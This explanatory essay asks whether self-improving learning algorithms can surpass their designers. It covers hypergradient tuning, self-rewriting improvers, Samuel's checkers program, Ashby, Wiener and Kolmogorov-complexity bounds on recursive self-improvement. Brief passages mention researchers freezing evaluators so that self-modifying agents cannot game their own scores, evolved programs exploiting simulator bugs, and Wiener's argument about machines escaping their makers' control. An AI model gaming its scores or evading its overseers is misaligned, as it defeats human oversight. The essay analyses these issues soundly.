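# Can a learning algorithm written by people improve itself beyond its designers' limits?

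## What would it mean for designers to bound a learning algorithm?

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into a predictor or a way of acting. It can produce a spam filter, for example, or a chess program that has trained by playing itself. People write the procedure but not the result, which is usually a long table of numbers fitted to examples. Some programs also change parts of the procedure itself, so that they learn differently afterwards. Whether the designers' knowledge, foresight and choices limit what such a program can eventually do depends heavily on what "limit" means.

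No learning algorithm can work from data alone. Any finite set of points lies on infinitely many curves, so a program that predicts the next point needs assumptions that favor some curves over others. These assumptions are called its inductive bias. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which determines which hypotheses a learner can express, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it tries them. In an ordinary learning program, the programmer chooses both, but a program that changes how it learns makes some of these choices itself.

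### From fitting a line to rewriting the fitter

Take a program that fits a straight line through the origin, y = wx, to some measurements. It has one unknown, the slope w. The author has decided to score each slope by its squared error, and if the measurements happen to lie on a line of slope 3, that error (suitably scaled) is f(w) = (w − 3)²/2. The program starts at w = 0, computes the gradient, w − 3, which gives the direction in which the error rises, and moves a little way in the opposite direction:

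new w = w − α × gradient

This is gradient descent, and α is the step size. With α = 0.1, the slope goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.57 and gradually approaches 3. The program finds this one number, but the programmer has fixed nearly everything else: the family of curves, the data, the update rule, the step size, the number of steps, the computer, and the evaluator, which is whatever scores a candidate (here, squared error).

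The program can also tune its own step size α by gradient descent, because the error depends on α as well as on w. The gradient of the error with respect to α is minus the product of the last two gradients for w. If those two have the same sign, the steps were too small and α grows. If the signs differ, the program overshot and α shrinks. In the example, the last two gradients are −3 and −2.7, with product 8.1. The program multiplies this by a "hyper-step size" κ, which a person set to 0.01, and adds the result to α. This raises α from 0.1 to 0.181, a value nobody chose, and the next step takes w to 0.79 instead of 0.57.

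*Gradient Descent* (Chandra, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) tunes κ the same way, then tunes the constant that tunes κ, and so on. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reached 77.48% accuracy after one pass through the data. From the same start, adding one self-tuning layer raised accuracy to 88.35%. Each further layer made the result roughly ten times less sensitive to the constant at the top, until there were five or six layers. People still have to choose that constant, however many layers there are, and starting values above 100 ruined every version tested. The underlying method was about 25 years old when *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Chu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rigorous analysis of when it converges.

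Now suppose the program can choose among three update rules: plain gradient descent, a version with momentum that carries over part of the previous step, and Adam, which adapts the step for each parameter separately. It fits fifty old data sets with each rule, compares the errors on points it had set aside, and from then on uses the rule with the lowest error. The program now has an inner loop that learns a task (a slope) and an outer loop that changes how the inner loop learns. Meta-learning is the use of experience from many tasks to learn part or all of a learning algorithm. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is the wider practice of searching automatically over architectures, settings, training methods or whole learning programs.

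The author no longer picks the rule but did write the list of three. That list is the search space, the set of candidates that an automated search can express and try. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis on automating AI research, criticizes several established methods for searching inside spaces that somebody defined beforehand or for needing training pipelines of a special mathematical form. Its remedy is to have a language model propose ideas in ordinary language and test them by running code. This greatly widens the space, but the author still supplies the outer loop, the evaluator and the data.

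The last step is to let the program rewrite the code that chooses among the rules. The instruction "Try each rule on fifty data sets and keep the best" is text in a file, so a program that can write code and has write access to the file can change it. It might drop hopeless rules after five data sets, or add a fourth rule of its own. This is self-modification, in which a program changes its own code, weights or learning rule.

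In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an "improver" that takes a program and a scoring function, queries the language model GPT-4 several times for better versions, and returns the best one. They then ran the improver on its own code. On a small set of tasks, the rewritten improver produced significantly better programs than the original did. They decline to call this full recursive self-improvement because the language model itself never changed.

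Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which each gain also makes the system better at producing further gains. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes it from self-modification and from self-improvement that soon stops. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to avoid detection modifies itself without improving. A program that optimises other programs for speed does improve when run on its own source code, but its gains soon run out, unlike those of recursive self-improvement. It might improve by perhaps 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon not at all.

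Later writers often set a lower standard. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires only that a change the system keeps also alters how it produces the next improvement. The improver of Zelikman and colleagues meets this standard because the rewritten code can do the next round of rewriting. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Yampolskiy's scale and finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the top level. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement exists. Better scores aren't enough to show that a system meets either standard, because a fixed update strategy can also produce a series of better and better agents, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*.

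Even at this last step, something stays fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can rewrite the part of themselves that does the rewriting. They can change their harness, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory around a language model that make it an agent. They cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule that selects which versions produce new ones. The researchers froze these parts partly so that the agents could not game their own scores. They also write that "Every implemented system has some fixed boundary", which includes at least its hardware, execution environment and objective. Adding a supervisor to improve the improver moves the boundary up one level, as does each further supervisor, much like the tower of step sizes.

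### Three claims that share a name

Someone who holds that designers bound a learning algorithm may have any of these in mind:

- **The knowledge claim:** the system cannot exceed what its authors know or can do.
- **The foresight claim:** the system cannot do what its authors did not foresee.
- **The structure claim:** the system cannot leave the structure its authors fixed.

The line-fitter is already a problem for the knowledge claim, since its author runs it because he does not know the slope. He could have worked it out with a pencil, though. Checkers is harder to dismiss. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) gave a computer the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features of a position that might matter, without saying how much each one mattered or whether it helped or hurt. He found that 8 to 10 hours of machine play were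 enough for a program to learn to play better than its author. One man's checkers is a modest standard, but it is the relevant one because the knowledge claim is about the program's own designer.

The structure claim held for the same program. Samuel had written the list of features, and playing could change a feature's weight but could not add a new feature. The program also could not change how it learned. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excludes it from the class of truly self-improving systems for that reason.

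*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects evidence against the foresight claim in first-hand reports from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by mutation and selection. Some of these runs exposed bugs that the researchers did not know they had written. A creature that exploits a bug in its simulator does something its author never foresaw and probably did not want, but it still makes only moves the simulator allows. The author was mistaken about what those moves were. One such case is enough to refute the claim that these surprises cannot happen, but the collection can't show how common they are, because the organisers picked a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions.

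The structure claim still holds, partly because it is close to the tautology that a program cannot change what it cannot change. It is informative only when we can identify the fixed structure and something worth having outside it. For example, the line-fitter can only produce lines of the form wx, so no step size, update rule or amount of computing will let it fit measurements that follow a parabola. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, described the general problem that a learner's fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to express the right concept, in which case the learner cannot learn it. They proposed a framework for extending the language automatically, but the framework itself is then fixed.

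A structure can also be so wide that it excludes almost nothing in principle. The agents of Zhang and colleagues consist of Python code, and Python can express any computable procedure. The limit then depends on how much of the space a search can reach in the time available. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) measures this by the length of the shortest solution to a task that the search finds with a given vocabulary and search budget, and counts the length as infinite if the search finds none. A new term is worth adding to the vocabulary if it saves more length in total across a family of tasks than its definition adds, and if it lets the search solve some tasks in the family that it could not solve within the budget before.

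Suppose the curve-fitter can build formulas out of addition, multiplication and constants, and has enough computing power to try formulas of up to ten symbols. A polynomial that approximates a few cycles of a sine wave is much longer than that, so the search fails, even though the polynomial is in the space of possible formulas. If the program is given a symbol for sine, the answer is only a handful of symbols long. The original vocabulary allowed a solution but made it too long to find, which in practice is the same as excluding it.

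### Limits that no author could remove

Some limits on a learning algorithm don't come from its designer. A rough test is whether a better designer could remove the limit. Someone cleverer than Samuel could have written a longer list of features for his checkers program. But Yampolskiy observes that checkers can be solved completely, and no designer could make a program that already plays perfectly learn to play better.

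Yampolskiy lists other limits of this sort. Physics restricts how fast any machine can compute and how little energy it can use. Some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, and for others, on the usual assumptions of complexity theory, exact answers to large cases will remain infeasible to compute. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being intelligent. By the no free lunch theorems, roughly, no learner beats the others when performance is averaged over every possible problem. Yampolskiy offers these as arguments against unlimited self-improvement, and they have force against it. But they would apply equally to a program that nobody had written, so they don't show that designers limit what their programs can become. He also thinks that existing systems are probably very far from these upper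 bounds.

Data and computing power can limit a program both because of mathematics and because of its author's choices. No program can determine a parabola's three free coefficients from two measurements alone, but it has only two because of the author's decisions or budget. A run that stops after an hour is limited in the same two ways. When a self-improving system levels off, the plateau alone doesn't show which kind of limit it has hit. Finding out requires changing one of the author's choices, holding the rest constant, and seeing whether the plateau moves.

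### Saying what "beyond foresight" means

Foresight is harder to determine than structure, because it depends on what someone was thinking. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet offered a usable substitute. He defines system-centric generalisation as the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered, and developer-aware generalisation as the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

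The two measures differ in whether they account for the developer's prior knowledge. Suppose an engineer studies a few thousand pictures and writes rules for telling cats from dogs. The finished program has not yet processed any pictures, so the system-centric measure counts every picture as new, including the ones the engineer studied. The developer-aware measure counts as new only pictures the engineer did not study. Chollet notes that the two measures are the same if one treats the developer as part of the system.

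He also describes a scale of generalisation. A sorting program with a proof of correctness does not generalise at all, because nothing about its inputs is uncertain. Local generalisation handles new cases of a known kind, or "known unknowns". Broad generalisation handles a whole category of tasks, including situations the creators could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The step-size tuner is low on this scale. The tuner's author may never have seen data with an error that steep, but he expected steepness to vary and built the tuner for that. If he had planned only for straight trends and the measurements followed a daily cycle, a program that added a sine term by itself would be handling something he had neither seen nor planned for.

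Chollet's notion covers unforeseen situations, but the foresight claim can also fail through unforeseen solutions. The creature that exploits a simulator bug finds a new solution to a task its author set, in a world its author built. Evidence that an algorithm can find unforeseen solutions is not necessarily evidence that it can handle unforeseen situations, or vice versa.

Testing for developer-aware generalisation requires knowing what the developers have seen. Chollet objected that even large collections of test tasks let developers know the tasks in advance, and he tried to avoid this with his own benchmark, ARC-AGI. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the benchmark's grid puzzles, in which the solver sees three to five examples of a transformation and must apply the rule to a new grid. The test puzzles differ from the training puzzles by design. *AI Competitions Provide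 the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls for something similar across generative AI, with tasks that the system has not met "in training or development", but it does not specify how different the tasks must be. Developers who have studied a public benchmark know its kind of task, even if they have not seen the particular puzzle. A high score on it is then weaker evidence that a system can handle what they did not foresee than the same score would have been when the benchmark was new.

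## Can a machine do better than its designer could tell it to?

The knowledge claim, that a system cannot exceed what its authors know or can do, rests on an argument older than electronic computers:

1. A machine does only what someone has instructed it to do.
2. Instructions contain only what the instructor knows.
3. Therefore a machine cannot surpass its instructor.

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956), a British psychiatrist and early theorist of self-regulating machines, gave an argument he described as well known: a device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than its designer can. He found this plausible enough to need a careful answer.

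### Lovelace's statement and Turing's replies

The usual source for the argument is Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her position has had defenders ever since. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, a much later essay, uses part of her sentence as a heading and holds that computers are valuable because they can't think and instead preserve human thoughts in a form that a machine can run.

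Lovelace's claim is weaker than the conclusion people draw from it. It limits the machine to methods that people can specify, but it doesn't limit how good the results can be. For example, someone can know how to order a machine to multiply two 1,000-digit numbers without knowing the product.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people believed machines could never surprise us because they wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

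*Computers and Automata* (Shannon, 1953) describes a machine that surprised its designers in this way. Shannon and E. F. Moore built it to play Hex, a board game in which one player tries to connect the top and bottom of the board with a chain of pieces and the other tries to connect the sides. The machine represented the pieces as positive and negative charges in an electrical network and moved to a particular saddle point in the resulting field. When it moved first, it won about 70% of its games against people, and it often chose odd-looking moves that its designers found to be sound when they analyzed them. But the machine did not learn, and with enough patience Shannon and Moore could have worked out every move from their own rule. The surprises are therefore evidence against the foresight claim, but much weaker evidence against the knowledge claim.

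Turing's other reply goes further. He suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then teaching it. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine. He also saw that this sounds paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to fix what it does, yet learning seems to change them. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

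Teaching can add to a finished program, and the teacher may know things that the programmer does not. The computer designer Maurice Wilkes doubted that the learning programs of the time made much use of this. *Can Machines Think?* (Wilkes, 1953) discusses a program that prints figures and becomes more likely to repeat a figure when the operator approves of it. An operator can teach it a favorite figure, but cannot teach it to print different figures after alternate stimuli, because the programmer did not allow for that. Wilkes called this programming "at one remove". He wanted a program that an operator could teach anything, whether or not the programmer had thought of it. He believed that writing one would need entirely new ideas, and that the program would presumably have to modify and extend itself. His complaint is about the kinds of lesson that a program can learn, so it supports the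 structure claim, but an operator can still use the allowed kinds to teach the program something its programmer never knew.

### Ashby's chess player

In 1952 Ashby took the question to one of the Macy conferences, where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists discussed control and communication in animals and machines. He asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, not just beat him by calculating further ahead. People already expected machines to win by calculation; according to Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". Ashby therefore limited the machine to seeing as far ahead as its designer, so if he could see only three moves ahead, so could the machine. It would then outplay him only if it judged positions better than any rules he could have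 given it.

He pointed out that a father who plays chess badly can have a son who plays it well, because the son's skill does not have to come from his father.

A mediocre chess player will write mediocre rules for choosing moves. Some of the best moves look like blunders to him, such as giving up a queen for an attack that succeeds ten moves later. His rules will reject these moves, and so will a machine that follows the rules, however quickly or accurately it does so. Ashby therefore wanted new ways of playing to come from a source that does not share the designer's opinions, such as random noise. The machine would vary its play at random, keep the variations that led to wins and drop the ones that led to losses. The designer would only need to recognise a win, which the rules of chess define, and not a good move.

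Two engineers in the room objected. Julian Bigelow doubted that noise could add any information, and Jerome Wiesner said trying the possibilities systematically would work just as well.

Both had a point. Suppose the designer has eight versions of the machine's rules and no idea which is best. He can pick one with three coin tosses, but he will pick the best only one time in eight, so he learns nothing about chess from the tosses, which was Bigelow's point. If the eight versions instead play a tournament long enough to identify the best one, the designer gains three bits of information, enough to pick out one version in eight. As Wiesner said, he gets the same three bits whether he enters the versions in random or numbered order. But Ashby's conclusion survives both objections, because the information comes from the results of the games. The variety can come from anywhere, even from a list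 the designer wrote himself, as long as he doesn't know which version will win.

(Strictly, the rules of chess already imply the result of a tournament between fixed programs, and this matters for the information-theoretic version of the argument. It doesn't rescue the knowledge claim, which is about what the designer knew.)

Turing had compared random and systematic trial two years earlier, using the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while drawing numbers at random, with repeats allowed, takes about 150 tries on average. But Turing preferred the random method for learning machines, because a systematic search may begin in a huge block that contains no solutions, and he thought a learning problem probably has many acceptable ones. So randomness can make a search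 faster or slower, but that is a separate question from where the knowledge comes from.

By 1956 Ashby mainly emphasized selection. He calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules are read as a code, a cubic centimetre of air produces a correct trigonometric identity more than a hundred thousand times a second. Nobody learns mathematics from this because the air produces false equations just as readily.

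Ashby answered the one-sentence argument by saying that selection can happen in two stages. A man shovelling coal cannot put out more energy than he takes in, yet he keeps a factory running because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. Similarly, someone who chooses a garden sieve is choosing the thing that will pick out the stones. Ashby also imagined choosing between two plumbers, a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

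The secretary can make the larger selection because somebody else has already compiled the numbers in the directory, although Ashby does not dwell on this. Coal likewise contains energy that the stoker did not put there. A machine that selects by results needs a comparable outside source, which for a chess player is the games. The introduction to a later collection of Ashby's papers makes much the same point about his chess argument, saying that the true designer of such a machine is its builder combined with the environment that sends it information.

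Selection by results can also be impractically slow. Ashby estimated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves for each side in a chess position with twenty pieces on the board. A search takes far less time if it can judge the parts of a solution separately. If a solution has a thousand parts with a hundred options for each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations but only 100,000 individual options, which would take a little over a day to test at one a second.

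### Samuel's checkers program

The checkers program with which Samuel surpassed his own play did judge the parts separately. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards on the assumption that each side would choose its best move. The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each t measures a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is a weight the program learned. The program used sixteen terms at a time, all from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied.

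To improve the weights, the program needed a standard of good play, and it had only the scoring formula that it was trying to improve. Samuel's way around this was to compare scores from different depths, since the formula matters less the further ahead a program looks. On each turn, the program compared the score it had given the position on its previous turn with the score it now obtained by looking ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, the old one had been too low, and the terms that had counted in the program's favor deserved more weight. For each term the program kept a running figure C for how well the term's sign agreed with the sign of this difference:

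new C = old C + (a − old C)/N

Here a is +1 if the signs agreed and −1 if they did not, and N rises in steps from 16 to 256 as moves accumulate, so a single move cannot change C much. The term with the largest C received the maximum weight. A term whose C was a third as large received an eighth of that weight, and a negative C reversed the term's sign. After every move the program recorded which term had the lowest C. A term that had come lowest eight times went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list replaced it.

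The program practiced by playing itself, as Go and chess programs would do decades later. One copy, Alpha, could change its formula after each move, while the other, Beta, kept its formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated this as a sign that Alpha was on the wrong track and set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero, which usually moved Alpha to a different region of possible formulas.

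Alpha started the first series of 28 games with arbitrarily chosen, equally weighted terms, and it played extremely poorly for the first seven. Some fairly good amateurs who played it between games 15 and 21 called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the series it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, and Samuel revised the program before a second series. He did not know the right signs for the terms, but after 13 or 14 games of that series the program had found that many of them had started with the wrong sign.

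Samuel did have to tell the program what winning meant, through a piece-advantage term it could not change. He noted that reversing the term's sign would make the program learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers. The fixed term also prevented a trivial solution in which the program made its scores agree perfectly by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

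The program beat Samuel, but it may not have outplayed him in Ashby's sense. Some of its advantage probably came from calculation, because it looked at least three moves ahead and sometimes as many as twenty, and Samuel did not restrict it to the depth he could manage. Its improvement during the first series is better evidence for Ashby's claim, because the program searched the same way throughout and only its judgment of positions changed. A stricter test would have matched the learned weights against the best weights Samuel could choose by hand, with equal search for both.

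The program's later fame went well beyond these results. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. In an analysis reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Jonathan Schaeffer points out that Nealey's tournament results never justified that description and that both sides blundered. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight games against the two players contesting the world championship.

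### Wiener against Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who named cybernetics, used the checkers program to attack the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and may be both effective and dangerous as a result. He conceded that the program could consider only a rigid set of factors. Still, after 10 to 20 hours it played markedly better than its programmer, and he saw originality in both its tactics and the weights it arrived at.

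Samuel, who wrote the program, replied in *Science* that September that Wiener was wrong. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

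Samuel had just shown that a program could learn to play better than its author, but here he was mostly denying that a machine has a will or intentions of its own. On that point he was right about his program: it played to win because he had set that goal, and it changed its weights by a procedure he had written. Wiener was right about performance. If "put in" means "put in by the programmer", Samuel's slogan is false of his own program, which produced good weights that he had never put in. The slogan is true if "put in" also covers everything the program learned from its games, but then it doesn't limit the program to what the programmer knew.

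Wiener also went further than the checkers evidence allows when he wrote that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel's program played better than he did, but that gave it no way to prevent him from stopping it, changing its settings or returning it to an earlier state. Wiener's stronger argument for a loss of control is that a machine, however well it plays games, may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the damage is done.

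Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. In comments he sent to an editor of Wiener's works, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", but also predicted that computers would take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. So he accepted that machines could become very capable, but rejected the idea that they would have purposes of their own.

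### The premise that fails

The premise that instructions contain only what the instructor knows is false, because an instruction can refer to facts its author doesn't know if the machine has a way to find them out. Samuel in effect instructed his program to give more weight to whichever terms predicted well, and he could write that instruction without knowing which terms they would be.

We can accept that a machine does only what someone has instructed it to do, but this proves much less than people have thought. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, insisted that someone must tell a computer "not merely what to do, but how". This is true of how Samuel's program learned, but not of how it played checkers. Samuel told it exactly how to adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but nobody told it what those weights should be.

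Only the weaker claim survives, that the author chose the procedure of variation and selection. Ashby himself later defended a strong form of it. According to the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he argued in 1962 that no system really organises itself. If a system's rule of behaviour seems to change as the system runs, its true rule is a larger one that stays the same. If an outside input changes the rule, the system is not doing the organising, and treating the source of that input as part of the system brings back a single fixed rule. Samuel's program fits this description, since it changed its weights about twenty times in an average game but never changed the rule for changing them.

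In Samuel's program, the fixed part constrained the result quite severely. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, published in 1967, Samuel reports that this form of learning was fast at first but soon reached a plateau, which he blamed on the "man-generated list of parameters". He had consulted some of the best checkers players in the world to improve the list, but they could not put most of what they knew into words that he could program. He then replaced the weighted sum with tables that could capture how features interact, and the program played much better, though it still relied on his list. In a 1980 draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he admitted that even players below master strength had learned to steer the new version into positions that it handled very badly. The obvious remedy was to let the program invent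 its own terms, but Samuel had written in 1959 that nobody had a satisfactory way of doing this, and in 1967 he reported no progress.

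## Can a program produce something more complex than itself?

While Ashby was asking whether a machine could outplay its designer, the mathematician John von Neumann was asking whether a machine could build something more complicated than itself. Living things produce offspring no simpler than themselves, and they descend from much simpler ancestors. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann explained why machines seem unable to do the same. If machine A can build machine B, A must contain a complete description of B, plus equipment to read the description and carry it out. B should therefore be simpler than A, and each later generation should be simpler still.

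### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann responded with a design for a machine that builds others from a large supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a 1966 book that Arthur Burks edited from von Neumann's lectures and manuscripts, sets it out:

- **A** builds any machine X from a description of X on a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. It uses up the description as it goes.
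- **B** turns one description into two copies.
- **C** controls the other two. It has B copy the description of X, has A build X from one copy, then attaches the other copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

None of the three can reproduce alone. But if X is A + B + C, the combination builds a second A + B + C with its own description, so it has reproduced itself. If X is A + B + C + D, where D is any other machine, the combination builds a machine with a part that it lacks itself.

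The builder has then made something more complex than itself only if we don't count the tape as part of the builder, because the tape already described D. Von Neumann acknowledged in 1948 that a more complex product needs longer instructions. For the machine and tape together to grow more complex, something has to change the tape, and he considered random changes. A change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation sterile, but a change to the description of D produces a machine that can still reproduce and passes on the altered D.

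He concluded that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to build machines as complicated as itself or more so. Machines with fewer parts can build only simpler ones, but above the minimum the process "can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, and his design doesn't prove that every smaller machine can build only simpler ones.

Von Neumann also had no definition of "complication". He described it as "the potentiality to do things". By this he meant how involved a machine's operations are, not how involved its structure is. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for the point at which complexity can grow by natural selection, not just for self-copying, which even crystals can do. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that language models have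 a similar threshold, which a system crosses once it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. They have no numerical measure of it either.

### The length of the shortest program

In the 1960s mathematicians defined the Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This is a precise measure of complexity, though not of the kind von Neumann had in mind.

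Three strings of a million bits each can have very different values of K. The first is 01 repeated half a million times, which a one-line program can print, so its K is tiny. The second is the first million binary digits of π. A short program can compute them, so K is again small, even though the digits look patternless. The third records a million coin tosses. Almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than one that lists the tosses, so its K is about a million. This is because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can have a program that short.

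Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount. A bigger difficulty is that no program can compute K for every string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the limits of proof. For any given formal system, there is a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's K exceeds it, even though the K of nearly all strings does.

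### The bound on a program that rewrites itself

*Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), a mailing-list message, lists K among arguments against recursive self-improvement: "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." (A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer.) This is nearly true, and the exact version is easy to derive.

Suppose a program P₁ takes no input and uses no random numbers. When it runs, it writes out a new program, P₂, which writes P₃, and so on. To reconstruct version n, we need only P₁, the number n, and a few lines of code that run each program in turn and stop at the nth. Together these make up a program that produces Pₙ. Since it takes about log₂ n bits to write down n,

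K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + small terms

The small terms cover the few lines of code and a marker for where n ends. Logarithms grow slowly, so the millionth version can exceed the first by only about 20 bits plus the small terms, and version 10²⁰ by about 67. By comparison, a one-megabyte program is 8 million bits long.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy credits the proof to a paper by Mahoney and concludes from it that only a "very limited amount of knowledge gain" would be possible in practice. He writes the bound as O(log n), omitting K(P₁) because it does not grow with n.

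The bound is correct, but it limits improvement only if a better program must have a higher K. Mahoney's definitions don't require this. As Yampolskiy reports them, a program is scored on its output after a given running time, and one version improves on another, roughly, if it scores higher in the same time. A program is recursively self-improving if it begins an endless sequence in which each version writes a better one. Mahoney wrote such a program. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes the message in which he announced the program, along with a draft of his paper, and called it "rather trivial".

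In an endless sequence of different programs, K must grow, because only finitely many programs have a K below any given value. But log₂ n bits are enough to tell n programs apart, so the bound allows any number of versions.

For example, let version n of a program contain a table of the first n million prime numbers and the code that writes version n + 1. At 24 bits per prime, the first table takes 3 megabytes, but its Kolmogorov complexity, K, is tiny because a few lines of code can regenerate it. Each version can instantly look up a million primes that the previous version would have had to compute. The table also helps to build the next one, since testing whether a number is prime only requires dividing it by the primes up to its square root. This program never finds a better method, and nobody would call it intelligent. But it keeps working out facts that its code only implied and storing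 them for immediate use. It can continue for as long as it has memory, and K grows only by the bits needed to write n.

### Perfect chess in a few kilobytes

Chess shows that K has little to do with usable ability. A chess program could contain only the rules and an instruction to look ahead as Samuel's checkers program did, but to follow every legal move and reply to the end of the game. It would need no scoring formula, since every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

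The program fits in a few kilobytes and would play perfectly given enough time, but it would never get to make its first move. If each position offers about 30 legal moves and a game lasts 40 moves a side, the program has to check 30⁸⁰, or about 10¹¹⁸, lines of play. Even at a billion billion lines a second, it would need about 10¹⁰⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

An ordinary chess program contains several megabytes of numbers fitted to records of human games, and its K may be a thousand times that of the perfect player. It plays worse than the perfect player would, but it is the only one of the two that anyone can play against. Self-improvement could add nothing to the few-kilobyte perfect player as measured by K, but it could add almost everything to what that program can do in an hour.

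AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. The rules and the training procedure are short, yet the resulting network takes up megabytes and plays at a superhuman level. If the training draws its random numbers from a deterministic generator, as computers usually do, the network's K is hardly more than that of the rules, the procedure and the generator's starting value. Finzi and colleagues argue that it would be absurd to conclude that AlphaZero therefore learned little or nothing. A description of the training procedure is equivalent to the trained network only for someone with unlimited computing power.

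The tournament between eight versions of Ashby's chess player is similar. Its result adds almost nothing to K, but the designer didn't know the result until the machine computed it.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes computing time into account. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they look for the one that describes the data in the fewest bits, counting both the program's length and the bits needed to correct its predictions. They call the length of that program the data's epiplexity. It measures how much structure an observer with that much computing time can learn from the data, and the remaining bits measure how much looks random to that observer.

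Unlike K, both parts can grow a great deal through computation alone. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 applications of a simple rule, starting from random patterns. There are only 256 rules of this kind, so eight bits can specify any of them. Under rule 15 there was little to learn, and the models soon predicted the outcome. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they kept improving as they trained and picked up much more structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so program length can't explain the difference. However, epiplexity doesn't measure ability, since the structure a model learns may be useless for a given task.

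Ignoring time also undermines a second argument that Yampolskiy reports, which resembles an entry on Mahoney's list. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then can. According to the argument, the rewriting was part of how the program solved the problem, so it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. But suppose the program spends a week rewriting itself and then solves the problem in a minute. Even if we say that the original solved the first problem in a week, the rewritten program will solve the next thousand problems of that kind in a minute each, which the original could not do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, compares this style of argument to "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*.

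### A task for which K does set a limit

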